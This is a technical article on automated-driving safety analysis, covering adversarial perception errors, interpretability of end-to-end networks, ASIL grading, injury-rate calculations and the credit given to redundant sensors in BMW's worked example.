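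Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, used a driving simulator to search for the most dangerous errors of this kind. They first deleted one vehicle at a time from the perception output to find those whose absence made the simulated car crash. They then shortened each gap in detection to the minimum that still caused the crash. Finally, they made random changes, restoring some detections and adding small position errors, and kept a change only if the perception score rose and the car still crashed.

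They tested two planners in a total of five scenarios, including overtaking a stationary vehicle. For both planners, they found perception errors that led to planning failures despite scoring very highly on standard perception metrics. These errors were isolated among the planner's possible inputs, so random testing would probably miss them. The search shows that such errors exist, but not how often a real perception network would make them. Even so, "the car loses a blocking vehicle for a second within braking distance" is a more useful entry in the list than "the detection rate falls below 95%".

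### When one network does everything

Even this kind of entry is hard to check with an end-to-end network. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) note in *Driving the Wrong Way* that developers lose the interfaces they used to test modules separately. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports that it is difficult to trace where an error began. If the car hits the stopped vehicle, the network may have failed to detect it, predicted that it would move off, or detected it and planned badly. Each of these failures needs a different fix, so developers may have to guess which data to add before they retrain the network.

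Many end-to-end systems keep some internal structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category networks that output objects, maps or predicted movements but whose parts are all trained together to produce a good plan. Developers can check whether the stopped vehicle appears in these intermediate outputs. This is useful, but a correct intermediate output does not guarantee a safe action. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes such outputs as clues to how the network understands a scene that give little insight into its inner workings.

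Developers can also study the network's internal numbers. Motzkus and Bernhard trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express these numbers as a combination of features, only some of which are active at once. Many features had a recognisable meaning, such as "car ahead". In one driving model, a "car ahead" feature influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at lights in the training data. Developers could therefore test the model at a red light with no car in front. Its average traffic-light score was a near-perfect 0.999, but this is weak reassurance because a scene with no traffic light also gets the full score. In another model, removing the rear camera's images did not change the features at all, which suggests that the network had not learned to use that camera.

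Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that seemed harmful. The overall driving score rose from 0.524 to 0.593, and most of the separate safety scores improved. But the score for making progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the model was also driving more cautiously. The benchmark replays recorded traffic in which other road users do not react to the car, and many features have no clear meaning. The method therefore seems better at suggesting failure modes to test than at showing that none are left.

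Developers can also change one thing in a scene and see whether the plan changes. If they erase the stopped vehicle from the images and the planned path stays the same, the network was probably ignoring it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* reports that a planner's internal features respond systematically to such edits. Guan and colleagues caution that the edits take substantial resources to produce in large numbers and are hard to make valid.

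Tests of the whole network's driving can also mislead. An open-loop test compares its planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. Suppose the human steered around the stopped vehicle with 30 centimetres to spare. A plan that runs half a metre closer would hit the vehicle but score well, while a plan to stop safely behind it would score badly. Guan and colleagues also cite research in which models did well on open-loop tests by relying heavily on the car's own motion data instead of its camera images. A closed-loop test lets the network drive in a simulator, where its mistakes affect what happens next. This gives stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how realistic the simulator is.

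For a narrow task, mathematical verification can cover conditions that nobody has driven in. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) examines networks that steer from camera images in poor visibility. The method tracks a whole range of inputs through the network's layers and calculates limits that the steering output cannot exceed. Tests at selected levels of disturbance passed a network that behaved worst at a level between them. The guarantee holds only for disturbances that someone has described mathematically. Guan and colleagues consider such verification of full driving networks much less developed than ordinary testing.

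Kou and colleagues extend STPA to the development process. They treat choices of training data and training goals as commands that can be unsafe. For example, developers might leave out scenes where vehicles weave between lanes at a motorway junction. The case study covers only end-to-end systems that still have recognisable modules. It identifies plausible problems but doesn't measure how many of them a different method would have missed.

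None of these techniques fully replaces a requirement that testers can check directly, such as BMW's 50-metre requirement for pedestrians. Assessing a network with less structure depends more on tests of the whole vehicle.

### Why nobody can prove the list complete

Werling and colleagues write of hazard identification that "no approach known to us can claim completeness". Every search starts from what the analysts thought to include, and even a thorough one may not find what they left out. A fault tree contains only causes of the events they put at the top. A failure mode analysis covers only the components and failures they listed, and STPA covers only the controllers and connections in their diagram.

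There is also no fixed list of what a vehicle might encounter in traffic. Waymo traces how each hazard could lead to harm, but Favarò and colleagues note that this is possible only for known hazards. They call finding the unknown ones "discovery". Their safety argument assumes a "sufficiently exhaustive" list of hazards, which is a lower standard than a complete list.

Even if the analysts knew every relevant factor, they could not test every combination. Twenty factors with five values each give about 95 trillion combinations. Many factors, such as fog density, also vary continuously, so some values between the tested ones always remain untested. Analysts also cannot check a learned network against a full specification, because nobody can write down every image that contains a pedestrian.

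Driving can put an upper bound on how often unlisted hazards occur. If a fleet drives a million representative hours without meeting one, the developer can be 95% confident that they occur less than about 3 times per million hours (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). That bound is 40 times BMW's illustrative limit for severe-or-worse injuries, 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so unlisted hazards alone could reach the limit if one encounter in 40 caused such an injury. The calculation also assumes that someone notices each new hazard, which is far from certain when most encounters end without a crash.

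## Scoring likelihood and severity

After listing the hazardous events, the team has to work out how dangerous each one is. It can grade the event with an ASIL, calculate how often the event would injure someone, or combine rough scores for likelihood and severity. These methods can give very different impressions of the same event. One example is BMW's partly blocked lane, where the car fails to react to a stopped vehicle and hits it.

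### Grading the event with an ASIL

ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity is the extent of harm to people, not property. Exposure is how often, or for what share of driving time, the vehicle is in a situation where the dangerous behaviour could cause harm. Controllability is how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) that these people can include passengers and people near the vehicle as well as the driver.

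The figures in this table are guide values from an annex to the standard.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% could |
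| 3 | More than a 10% chance of life-threatening or fatal injuries | Monthly or more often, or 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive, or over 10% of driving time | (no such class) |

The standard uses a lookup table to turn the three classes into an ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives an easier method, adding up the class numbers, that produces the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is "QM" (quality management), which means the company's ordinary quality process is enough. An event in class 0 on any scale needs no ASIL. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that inflates for no reason as an example of ASIL D, failed brake lights as ASIL B, and the loss of both rear lights as ASIL A.

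Werling and colleagues rate the partly blocked lane S3, E2 and C3. The crash could easily kill someone, and nobody is likely to prevent it, since the person in the driver's seat is looking elsewhere and the stopped vehicle will not move. They don't explain the exposure class, but it fits the guide values. The situation occurs about once every 50 operating hours, or about three times a year for someone who uses the system for 150 hours a year. The classes add up to 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, which gives ASIL B.

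The ASIL describes how much is at stake if the car fails to react, and therefore how carefully engineers have to work to prevent that failure. None of the three scales measures how often the failure happens, so assessors rate the event as if the system had no internal safeguards. They also have to choose the classes conservatively, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains.

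### Calculating an injury rate

BMW's team also calculates how often each event would hurt someone. For a situation that is over quickly, such as the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues use

injury rate = situation rate × chance of dangerous behaviour × chance of collision × chance of injury.

With 0.02 encounters per hour and a 0.1 chance of death, a car that never reacts and always collides would cause

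0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour,

or one death every 500 hours. To find the largest acceptable chance of dangerous behaviour, the team turns the formula around and inserts the event's risk budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour:

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one failure in two million encounters. The team repeats the calculation for less severe injuries, and the strictest answer becomes the requirement.

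Other situations last a long time, and the car can fail at any moment while it is in them. An example is following a truck, where the car might brake too weakly or even accelerate. The formula is then

injury rate = share of driving time in the situation × rate of dangerous behaviour during it × chance of collision × chance of injury.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car spends a fifth of its time behind trucks, that half of the failures there cause a collision, and that a tenth of the collisions are fatal. A budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour then allows 10⁻⁹ / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, or one in 10 million hours spent behind trucks. The two formulas are easy to mix up. Checking the units helps, because multiplying a situation rate by a failure rate gives units of "per hour squared", which can't be an injury rate.

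The first calculation is sometimes enough, as with the falling tree. The team started from one reported incident on German motorways in ten years and cautiously assumed one every five years. It adjusted this for the total number of lanes, the gap the car leaves and its speed in a traffic jam, and got 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous falls per hour. If the car does not react, the formula gives 6 × 10⁻⁹ × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, which BMW's example accepts without further risk reduction. The event also needs no ASIL under ISO 26262, because it is in class E0. This result is not directly comparable with the one for the blocked lane, because the 0.1 is the chance of a severe injury here and the chance of death there.

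Werling and colleagues never accept a long-lasting situation in this way, because the car spends too much of its time in such situations.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does much the same calculation with times instead of rates. It sets a minimum average time between accidents for each band of impact speed, since faster impacts do more harm. Dividing the average time between encounters by this minimum gives the allowed chance of a crash per encounter. For example, if a car meets a pedestrian in its path every 10 hours and may have a certain kind of crash at most once in 100 million hours, it may crash that way in at most one in 10 million encounters.

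The result can only be as accurate as the estimate of how often each situation occurs, which teams often take from human driving. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that automated vehicles may drive differently, so human data may not reflect the situations they will meet. In a traffic jam, for example, other vehicles will probably cut in front of an automated car more often if it leaves a longer gap than a human driver would.

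### Multiplying scores and looking up matrices

Many teams use much rougher numbers. Failure mode and effects analysis usually includes a step that ranks failures by risk, as *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes for vehicle cameras. Teams usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a high detection score means the failure is hard to catch in time. They then rank the failures by the product of the three scores, called the risk priority number.

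In *UDMC*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a version of this for their own decision-making and control software, which they tested in simulation. They multiplied severity by occurrence, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and dropped the detection score because no human is there to intervene.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate lane markings in the map | 6 | 3 | 18 |
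| Wrong prediction of another vehicle's path | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Unreliable data from the vehicle's radio link | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Poor choice of overall route | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A wrong prediction has a severity of 8, because it could cause a sideswipe that rolls a vehicle over, and an occurrence of 2, so it scores 16. Choosing a poor route has a severity of only 2, but if the software did it much more often, with an occurrence of 8, it would also score 16. A team that ranks failures by score would treat the two as equally urgent, even though the first could kill someone and the second wastes time.

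The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. Lane markings come first by two points, but if the assessors had rated their severity 5 instead of 6, lane markings would have scored 15 and come second. Their occurrence score is high partly because the simulator's maps contained many faulty markings, so it is weak evidence of how often markings are faulty on real roads.

The scores are also ordinal, meaning that they only put things in order, so multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning. An occurrence of 8 is more frequent than an occurrence of 1, but not necessarily eight times as frequent. Suppose an assessor gives the partly blocked lane a severity of 9, and an occurrence of 8 if the car never reacts and 1 if it meets BMW's requirement. The product falls from 72 to 9, so the safeguards appear to make the event eight times safer, when they make it two million times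 safer according to the injury-rate formula.

Dropping the detection score also seems questionable. A self-driving car that detects that its camera has gone black can stop, but one whose network wrongly classifies the road as empty with high confidence will drive on. This difference matters more without a human driver. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, keeps detectability as one of its criteria.

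A risk matrix avoids the multiplication. The assessor picks a row for likelihood and a column for severity and reads the rating from the cell. The American military standard MIL-STD-882 uses qualitative levels of this kind. Here is an invented matrix, where likelihood is the rate of the dangerous behaviour per hour of driving:

| Likelihood | Light injury | Severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
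| Frequent (above 10⁻³) | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³) | Medium | Medium | High |
| Remote (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵) | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Improbable (below 10⁻⁷) | Low | Low | Medium |

If the car never reacts to the blocked lane, it misbehaves 0.02 times per hour and the rating is "high", which is reasonable. If it meets BMW's requirement, it misbehaves 0.02 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸ times per hour and the rating is "medium". But a design that misbehaves nine times as often, at 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, is in the same cell of the matrix, even though it would cause 9 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, almost twice the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for all hazards together in BMW's example. The matrix is therefore good enough for deciding that the blocked lane must be dealt with, but not for deciding when the risk has been reduced enough.

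### Controllability when nobody is driving

ISO 26262's controllability scale assumes that people can react. This assumption was a problem when the Volpe Center, a US government transport research institute, assessed automated lane centring at every level of automation. Its analysts could not judge how well a driver would control a vehicle that might have no steering wheel or pedals, so they assigned the most conservative class, C3. For Level 2 systems, they considered both an attentive driver and a foreseeably inattentive one.

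C3 is the sensible default, but a lower class could be justified when other road users can prevent harm. For example, if a self-driving car brakes for nothing, the driver behind may well manage to stop, whereas nobody can prevent harm this way in the blocked-lane case. At C3, the ASIL of a potentially fatal event depends only on exposure, rising from A at E1 to D at E4.

Some researchers would include the driving system itself when rating controllability. Putze and colleagues propose adding it to the people whose reactions determine controllability, since ISO 21448 claims to cover all levels of automation. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) defines controllability as the ability of "the driver or system" to prevent the hazard. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) bases the rating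 only on how well the minimal risk manoeuvre can avoid or reduce the harm.

This fits how such vehicles work, but it can make the assessment circular. Suppose a team counts the car's emergency braking and therefore rates the blocked lane C1. The total falls to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is QM. ISO 26262 would then require no special care in developing the emergency braking, even though the low grade depends on the braking working. It seems better to use controllability only for what people can do and count the system's own safeguards separately.

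The injury-rate formula handles this more naturally because the reliability of the car's own response is part of the chance of dangerous behaviour, while other people's reactions are part of the chance of collision. The assessor has to estimate both but can keep them separate.

### What an ASIL requires of a neural network

For software, ISO 26262 lists development methods and how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example of error-handling mechanisms in software design. At ASIL C, the only mechanism the standard highly recommends is graceful degradation, which means falling back to reduced operation. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

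The ASIL also sets numerical limits for random hardware failures, and engineers can check these using databases of component failure rates. It sets no such limit for software. Werling and colleagues explain that there is no broadly accepted method for validating software reliability statistically, so the industry relies on processes that worked in past projects.

This makes some sense for ordinary code, where a careful review can find a mistake and a programmer can fix it. It works less well for a neural network that detects stopped vehicles. The team can follow every process recommended for ASIL B and still not know whether the network misses one vehicle in a thousand or one in a million. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for machine learning, doesn't vary its methods by integrity level.

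Many perception failures also fall outside the grade. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, assessed lane centring under ISO 26262, it excluded sensor failures not caused by malfunctioning electronics, such as those due to poor lighting, and noted that they need additional analysis.

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 was adapted, does connect its grades to failure rates. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) run from SIL 1, at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, to SIL 4, at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. BMW's requirement for the blocked lane comes to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, the strictest level. The same event is rated only ASIL B, the second-lowest ASIL, under ISO 26262. Neither grade is a mistake, because the two scales measure different things and have no official conversion between them. But the ASIL B rating does not mean that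 the car can miss the stopped vehicle fairly often.

BMW keeps both results. ASIL B determines how the team develops the hardware and software, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ is the performance the whole system must achieve. *Risk Management Core* (2023) argues for a similar separation. It finds that ISO 26262 merges the amount of risk reduction with the integrity of the measures that provide it, and that automated driving needs an explicit statement of probability and severity.

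The team still has to turn the requirement into something it can measure in a network. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) does this for one simulated braking scenario by counting missed detections in a run of 150 camera frames. A collision became possible at 19 misses, but an S3 collision was impossible with fewer than 35. Developers can therefore limit how often misses reach 19 and set a stricter limit on how often they reach 35. These limits are much closer to a usable specification than an ASIL is, although the counts apply only to that scenario.

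### How much a class can hide

Two events with the same severity, exposure and controllability classes can differ greatly in risk. For example, all events in S3, E3 and C3 get ASIL C. By the guide values, the situation might take up anywhere from 1% to 10% of driving time. The share of people who fail to avoid the harm might be anywhere from just over 10% to 100%, and the chance that the harm is life-threatening or fatal has the same range. Each range spans a factor of about ten, so the combined risk can differ by a factor of about a thousand.

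A small or irrelevant difference can also change the grade. A commuter's car that meets the blocked lane three times a year is in E2. A robotaxi that drives 4,000 hours a year would meet it 80 times at the same hourly rate, which puts it in E3 and raises the event from ASIL B to ASIL C. The risk per hour is identical, so the robotaxi drives no less safely, though one could argue that it deserves more care because it will cause more harm over its life.

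Exposure also depends on how finely the team divides traffic into situations. Suppose a situation takes up 5% of driving time, which is E3. If the team splits it into ten variants by weather and lighting, each takes up about 0.5%, which is E2, and every variant gets a lower ASIL than the original. Under ISO 26262, assessors should not lower the grade inappropriately in this way, but they have to judge what is inappropriate. Splitting a situation doesn't lower its calculated injury rate, because the variants' rates add up to the original rate.

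Controllability is probably the hardest class to judge. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) collected 3,000 industrial assessments of a single malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it shouldn't. Two safety engineers reviewed each assessment and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest. That is fairly good agreement, but the two engineers had trained together on the definitions and were reviewing existing assessments. Teams working separately from scratch would probably agree less.

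In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts chose E4, S3 and C1, which gives ASIL B, because the driver has room to react. A language model output C3 instead of C1, which gives ASIL D. Wu and colleagues count this as an error, which is correct for a car with a driver, but the model's answer would be better if nobody were at the wheel.

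The test covered nine language models, including GPT-5.5. The models usually described who was at risk correctly but graded the risk poorly. The best score for the ASIL was 0.261 on a measure that weights all grades equally and gives 1 for perfect answers. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made the grading worse. The share of ASIL A, B and C events that they wrongly rated as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Newer models may do better, but a team using any of them should check the controllability ratings first.

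### Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

An injury rate can look more certain than it is. The 0.02 and the 0.1 in the blocked-lane calculation are both estimates, so any error in them carries over to the requirement of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If both are too low by that much, the true unmitigated rate is four times higher and the car must fail in no more than 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. If both are too high, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Designing for the worst combination is safe but probably excessive, since two independent estimates are unlikely to both be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. If a factor of two is the 95% range for each, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the product is a factor of 2^√2 ≈ 2.7. The limit is then between about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.3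 × 10⁻⁶, and a cautious team would design for the lower figure. With more inputs, or distributions that don't combine this simply, the team can draw thousands of random values for each input and calculate the risk for each draw, which is roughly what BMW does before release.

The chance of dangerous behaviour is uncertain too. Werling and colleagues estimate that a sensor that detected the pedestrian in all of 1,000 test encounters still has a failure probability of 1/1,002, using a formula that amounts to (failures + 1) / (encounters + 2). By the same formula, showing a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ directly would require about two million encounters with blocked lanes without a failure. At one blocked lane every 50 hours, this would take 100 million hours of driving, which is why BMW's design relies on redundant sensors instead.

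Multiplying averages can hide a large error when one condition affects both failures and injuries, as with BMW's trucks. Suppose half of the encounters with a blocked lane happen in slow traffic, where the car fails in 1 × 10⁻⁷ of them and 2% of collisions are fatal. The other half happen in faster traffic, where the car fails in 9 × 10⁻⁷ and 18% of collisions are fatal. The averages are 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10%, exactly as in BMW's example, so the event appears to meet its budget of 10⁻⁹. Calculating the two halves separately gives

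0.02 × ½ × (1 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.02 + 9 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.18) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour,

which is 64% over the budget.

Sometimes a large uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. One falling tree in ten years is very little evidence, but even if dangerous falls were two and a half times as common as BMW's example assumes, they would use up only about 2% of the limit for severe injuries, so the team can accept the risk without collecting more data on falling trees.

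### Scoring without data

The best argument for qualitative scoring is that teams often lack the data for anything else. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* makes this argument for air taxis, where a lack of past data makes conventional risk assessment difficult. Its experts score each unsafe action by how much it disrupts operations, how easily someone could detect it and who else it affects. They consider factors such as whether existing regulations already deal with the problem, rather than estimating a frequency from past events.

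Early in a project, a developer of self-driving cars has no fleet to collect data from. It mostly needs to know which hazards to work on first, and a rough ranking may be enough for that. An invented probability could also do harm, because people may forget it was made up. Grading also has a good record in the industry. *Risk Management Core* criticises ISO 26262's approach for automated driving but accepts that the approach worked for driver assistance systems.

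These are good reasons to use classes for early sorting and for deciding how carefully to develop software, but weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether. An assessor who puts the blocked lane in E2 has already guessed how often it happens. Writing down "between once in 20 hours and once in 200" takes no more knowledge, and it lets colleagues see how unsure the guess is and correct it when data arrive. The team also needs numbers to add up the risk from many events, because it can't add an ASIL B to an ASIL C and compare the result with a limit on deaths per hour.

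## Sensor failure and the credit given to redundant sensors

BMW's example takes credit for combining a camera, a lidar and a radar to meet its target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the partly blocked lane. This assumes that the sensors fail together much less often than any of them fails alone. How much credit is justified depends on how the sensors fail, especially on how often one condition affects several of them.

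### How sensors fail

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. Some come from damage, as when a stone cracks the lens or a bumpy road shifts the lidar on its mount. Others, such as snow on the lens or laser pulses from another car, come from the surroundings and leave the sensor intact. The table gives examples of both and adds faults in radar, positioning and timing.

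| Sensor | Failure | What the software receives | Easy to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Loss of power or data connection | Nothing | Yes |
| Camera | Mud, snow or ice on the lens | An image with part of the scene hidden | If the patch is large |
| Camera | Glare from low sun or headlights | An overexposed image | Often, but perhaps too late |
| Camera | Shifted colour balance | A sharp image in the wrong colours | No |
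| Lidar | Worn-out laser beams | Fewer points, so small or distant objects may vanish | Usually, by counting points |
| Lidar | A knock that turns or shifts the unit | A complete scan with everything in the wrong place | No |
| Lidar | Pulses from another car's lidar | False distances | Sometimes |
| Radar | Filtering that removes stationary objects along with the background | No object | No |
| Radar | Ice or wet snow on the cover | Weak echoes | Not on an empty road |
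| Satellite positioning | A tunnel | No position | Yes |
| Satellite positioning | Signals that bounce off buildings | A plausible position, several metres off | No |
| Two sensors | Clocks that disagree | Two positions for one moving object | Only by comparing them |

A camera that stops working is a fairly safe failure, because the computer detects the missing images almost at once and can begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. Failures that produce plausible data are more dangerous. If a lidar has turned by two degrees, it places a vehicle 50 metres ahead about 1.7 metres to one side (50 × tan 2°), which could shift the vehicle's apparent position from the middle of the car's lane to the edge. If a sensor's clock is a tenth of a second out, a car driving at 50 km/h will have a 1.4-metre error in its measured distance to a stationary object. An iced-up radar that detects nothing gives the software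 the same data as a working radar on a clear road.

Comparing the sensors' outputs reveals some of these failures. If the lidar consistently places vehicles 1.7 metres to the right of where the camera does, one of the two sensors is probably misaligned, although the comparison alone doesn't show which. Software monitors can catch some other failures, but the risk assessment has to credit them separately.

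### Fusion, voting and a separate safety channel

Fusion software merges the measurements from several sensors into one description of the scene. A common method gives each measurement a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose a camera estimates that a stopped vehicle is 50 metres away, with a typical error of 5 metres, while the lidar measures 40 metres, with a typical error of 0.2 metres. The weights are 0.04 and 25, so the fused distance is

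(0.04 × 50 + 25 × 40) / 25.04 ≈ 40.02 metres.

This estimate is excellent if the lidar is working. If the lidar has a hidden fault and the true distance is 50 metres, the fused estimate has nearly the same error as the lidar's, because the software still weights the lidar as if it were working. Fusion therefore protects the car well against random error but can protect it poorly against a hidden fault in the sensor it weights most heavily.

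Voting, as in BMW's emergency braking, keeps the sensor channels separate and counts their requests to brake. Suppose each of three channels misses a real obstacle in one of 1,000 encounters, and also reports a false obstacle on one of 1,000 stretches of empty road. If the channels err independently, the results are:

| The car brakes if | Missed obstacles | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any channel requests it | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
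| At least two channels request it | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three channels request it | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

BMW's example uses two-out-of-three voting, which requires at least two of the three possible requests before the car brakes. If the car braked on any single request, it would miss fewer obstacles but would often stop unnecessarily with traffic close behind.

BMW's production car uses both fusion and voting. Werling and colleagues explain that its comfort function uses fused data from all the sensors. Each sensor type also has a separate channel that calculates safety limits from its own data. If the car breaks the limits of at least two of these channels, it switches to a safe fallback path. An error in the fused data therefore doesn't disable the emergency check.

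### Why different sensors overlap only in part

Voting requires sensors that can all detect the same thing. Cameras, lidar and radar can all detect a stopped vehicle, but only the camera can detect the colour of a traffic light. A car with all three types of sensor may therefore have just one way to detect a red light, unless it also receives the light's state by radio or from a map service.

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, describe this as incomplete redundancy, a term they take from earlier work by Cassel and colleagues. They recommend judging sensors by what the car can still do after a failure, not by how many sensors it has. What it can still do may vary by direction, since a car that loses one lidar unit may still have lidar but no lidar coverage on its left side. The abilities it needs also depend on what it has to do next,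 because stopping in its lane requires less information than finishing the journey.

Weather can remove the overlap too. Suppose thick fog blinds the camera and the lidar, but the radar still detects the stopped vehicle. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the car doesn't brake because only the radar requests it, so the risk assessment can't give the radar any credit here, even though it works perfectly. The car has to detect the fog and either change the voting rule or stop driving. Werling and colleagues assume that the car monitors for extreme weather and failed components and responds with a driver takeover or a minimal risk manoeuvre. Their example system also doesn't operate in rain.

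### Working out BMW's two-out-of-three vote

To see how much a vote can help, Werling and colleagues imagine a test with 1,000 representative pedestrian encounters. The three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. With their formula of (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), the estimated miss rates are

p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002,

or about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The added 1 and 2 prevent the team from treating a sensor as perfect just because it hasn't failed yet.

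The vote fails if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one encounter in 91,000. Each of the three products is the chance that a particular pair both miss. The last term corrects for triple misses, which the products count three times.

If the team tested only whether the car stopped, it would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Testing the sensors separately takes 1,000, so the vote reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

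The estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is 22 times the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷. This is easy to overlook because a later example by Werling and colleagues uses the same counts for the blocked lane but prints the miss rates ten times too low, as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. At those rates, the vote would fail only 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ of the time and would appear to meet the target. With the correct formula, the team would need about 2,450 encounters in which no sensor missed, since 3 × (1/2,450)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷. That many encounters is feasible on a test track, unlike two million, but is enough only if the misses are independent.

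### When the sensors miss together

Suppose that 1% of encounters share some condition, such as low sun on a wet road, in which each sensor misses 10% of the time. Suppose also that the misses are independent of each other within the condition. The vote then fails in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

of these encounters. The condition alone therefore makes the vote fail in 0.01 × 0.028 = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ of all encounters. That is about 25 times the independent estimate, and 560 times the target.

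The 1,000-encounter test would probably not reveal the problem. About 10 encounters would involve the condition, and each sensor would miss about one of those, so the team should expect results like 0, 1 and 2 misses. The expected number of failed votes is only 0.28, so the chance of seeing none is 76% (e⁻⁰·²⁸ ≈ 0.76). The same test results are therefore compatible with a failure rate of either 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ or 2.8 × 10⁻⁴.

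Testing in the suspected condition makes the problem much easier to find, but the hard part is thinking of that condition. In 100 encounters with low sun on a wet road, each sensor would miss about 10 times, and the vote would fail about three times.

A more diverse set of sensors helps, but perhaps less than expected. If the condition affects two of the three sensors, and the third misses 0.1% of the time, the vote still fails in about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ of all encounters, because the two affected sensors outvote the unaffected one. If the condition affects only one sensor, the figure falls to 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. Most of the benefit therefore comes from ensuring that no condition badly affects two sensors.

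Shared components can cause the same problem as shared weather. The lane estimate that BMW's example channels share combines the camera with a map and satellite positioning. Werling and colleagues leave its errors out of the blocked-lane calculation for simplicity. Elsewhere, they imagine 2,000 hours of driving without a lane-estimation failure, which gives an estimated rate of 1/2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If each failure lasted ten seconds, the estimate would be wrong for

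5 × 10⁻⁴ × 10/3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶

of the time. That is almost three times the target, before counting any sensor misses. Not every error in the lane estimate would hide the stopped vehicle, but 2,000 hours of clean data are clearly too few to ignore the possibility.

### Modelling shared causes

Engineers can make some shared causes of failure less likely. Werling and colleagues propose basing the three channels on different physical principles and training their neural networks on independent data sets. If the networks shared training data that lacked an unusual kind of trailer, all three might miss it. The team also checks the training and evaluation software, since an error there could affect every channel. These measures make it more reasonable to assume that the channels fail independently, but they don't prove it.

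The team represents the remaining shared causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability model for each element. In the simplest case, arrows run from "low sun" to each sensor's chance of a miss. The team estimates the miss rates separately with and without low sun, then calculates

P(vote fails) = Σ P(condition) × P(vote fails given the condition),

adding up over all the conditions. This requires splitting the test data by condition, so the team needs enough encounters in each. The network can also include effects beyond the sensors, such as rain that both shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances.

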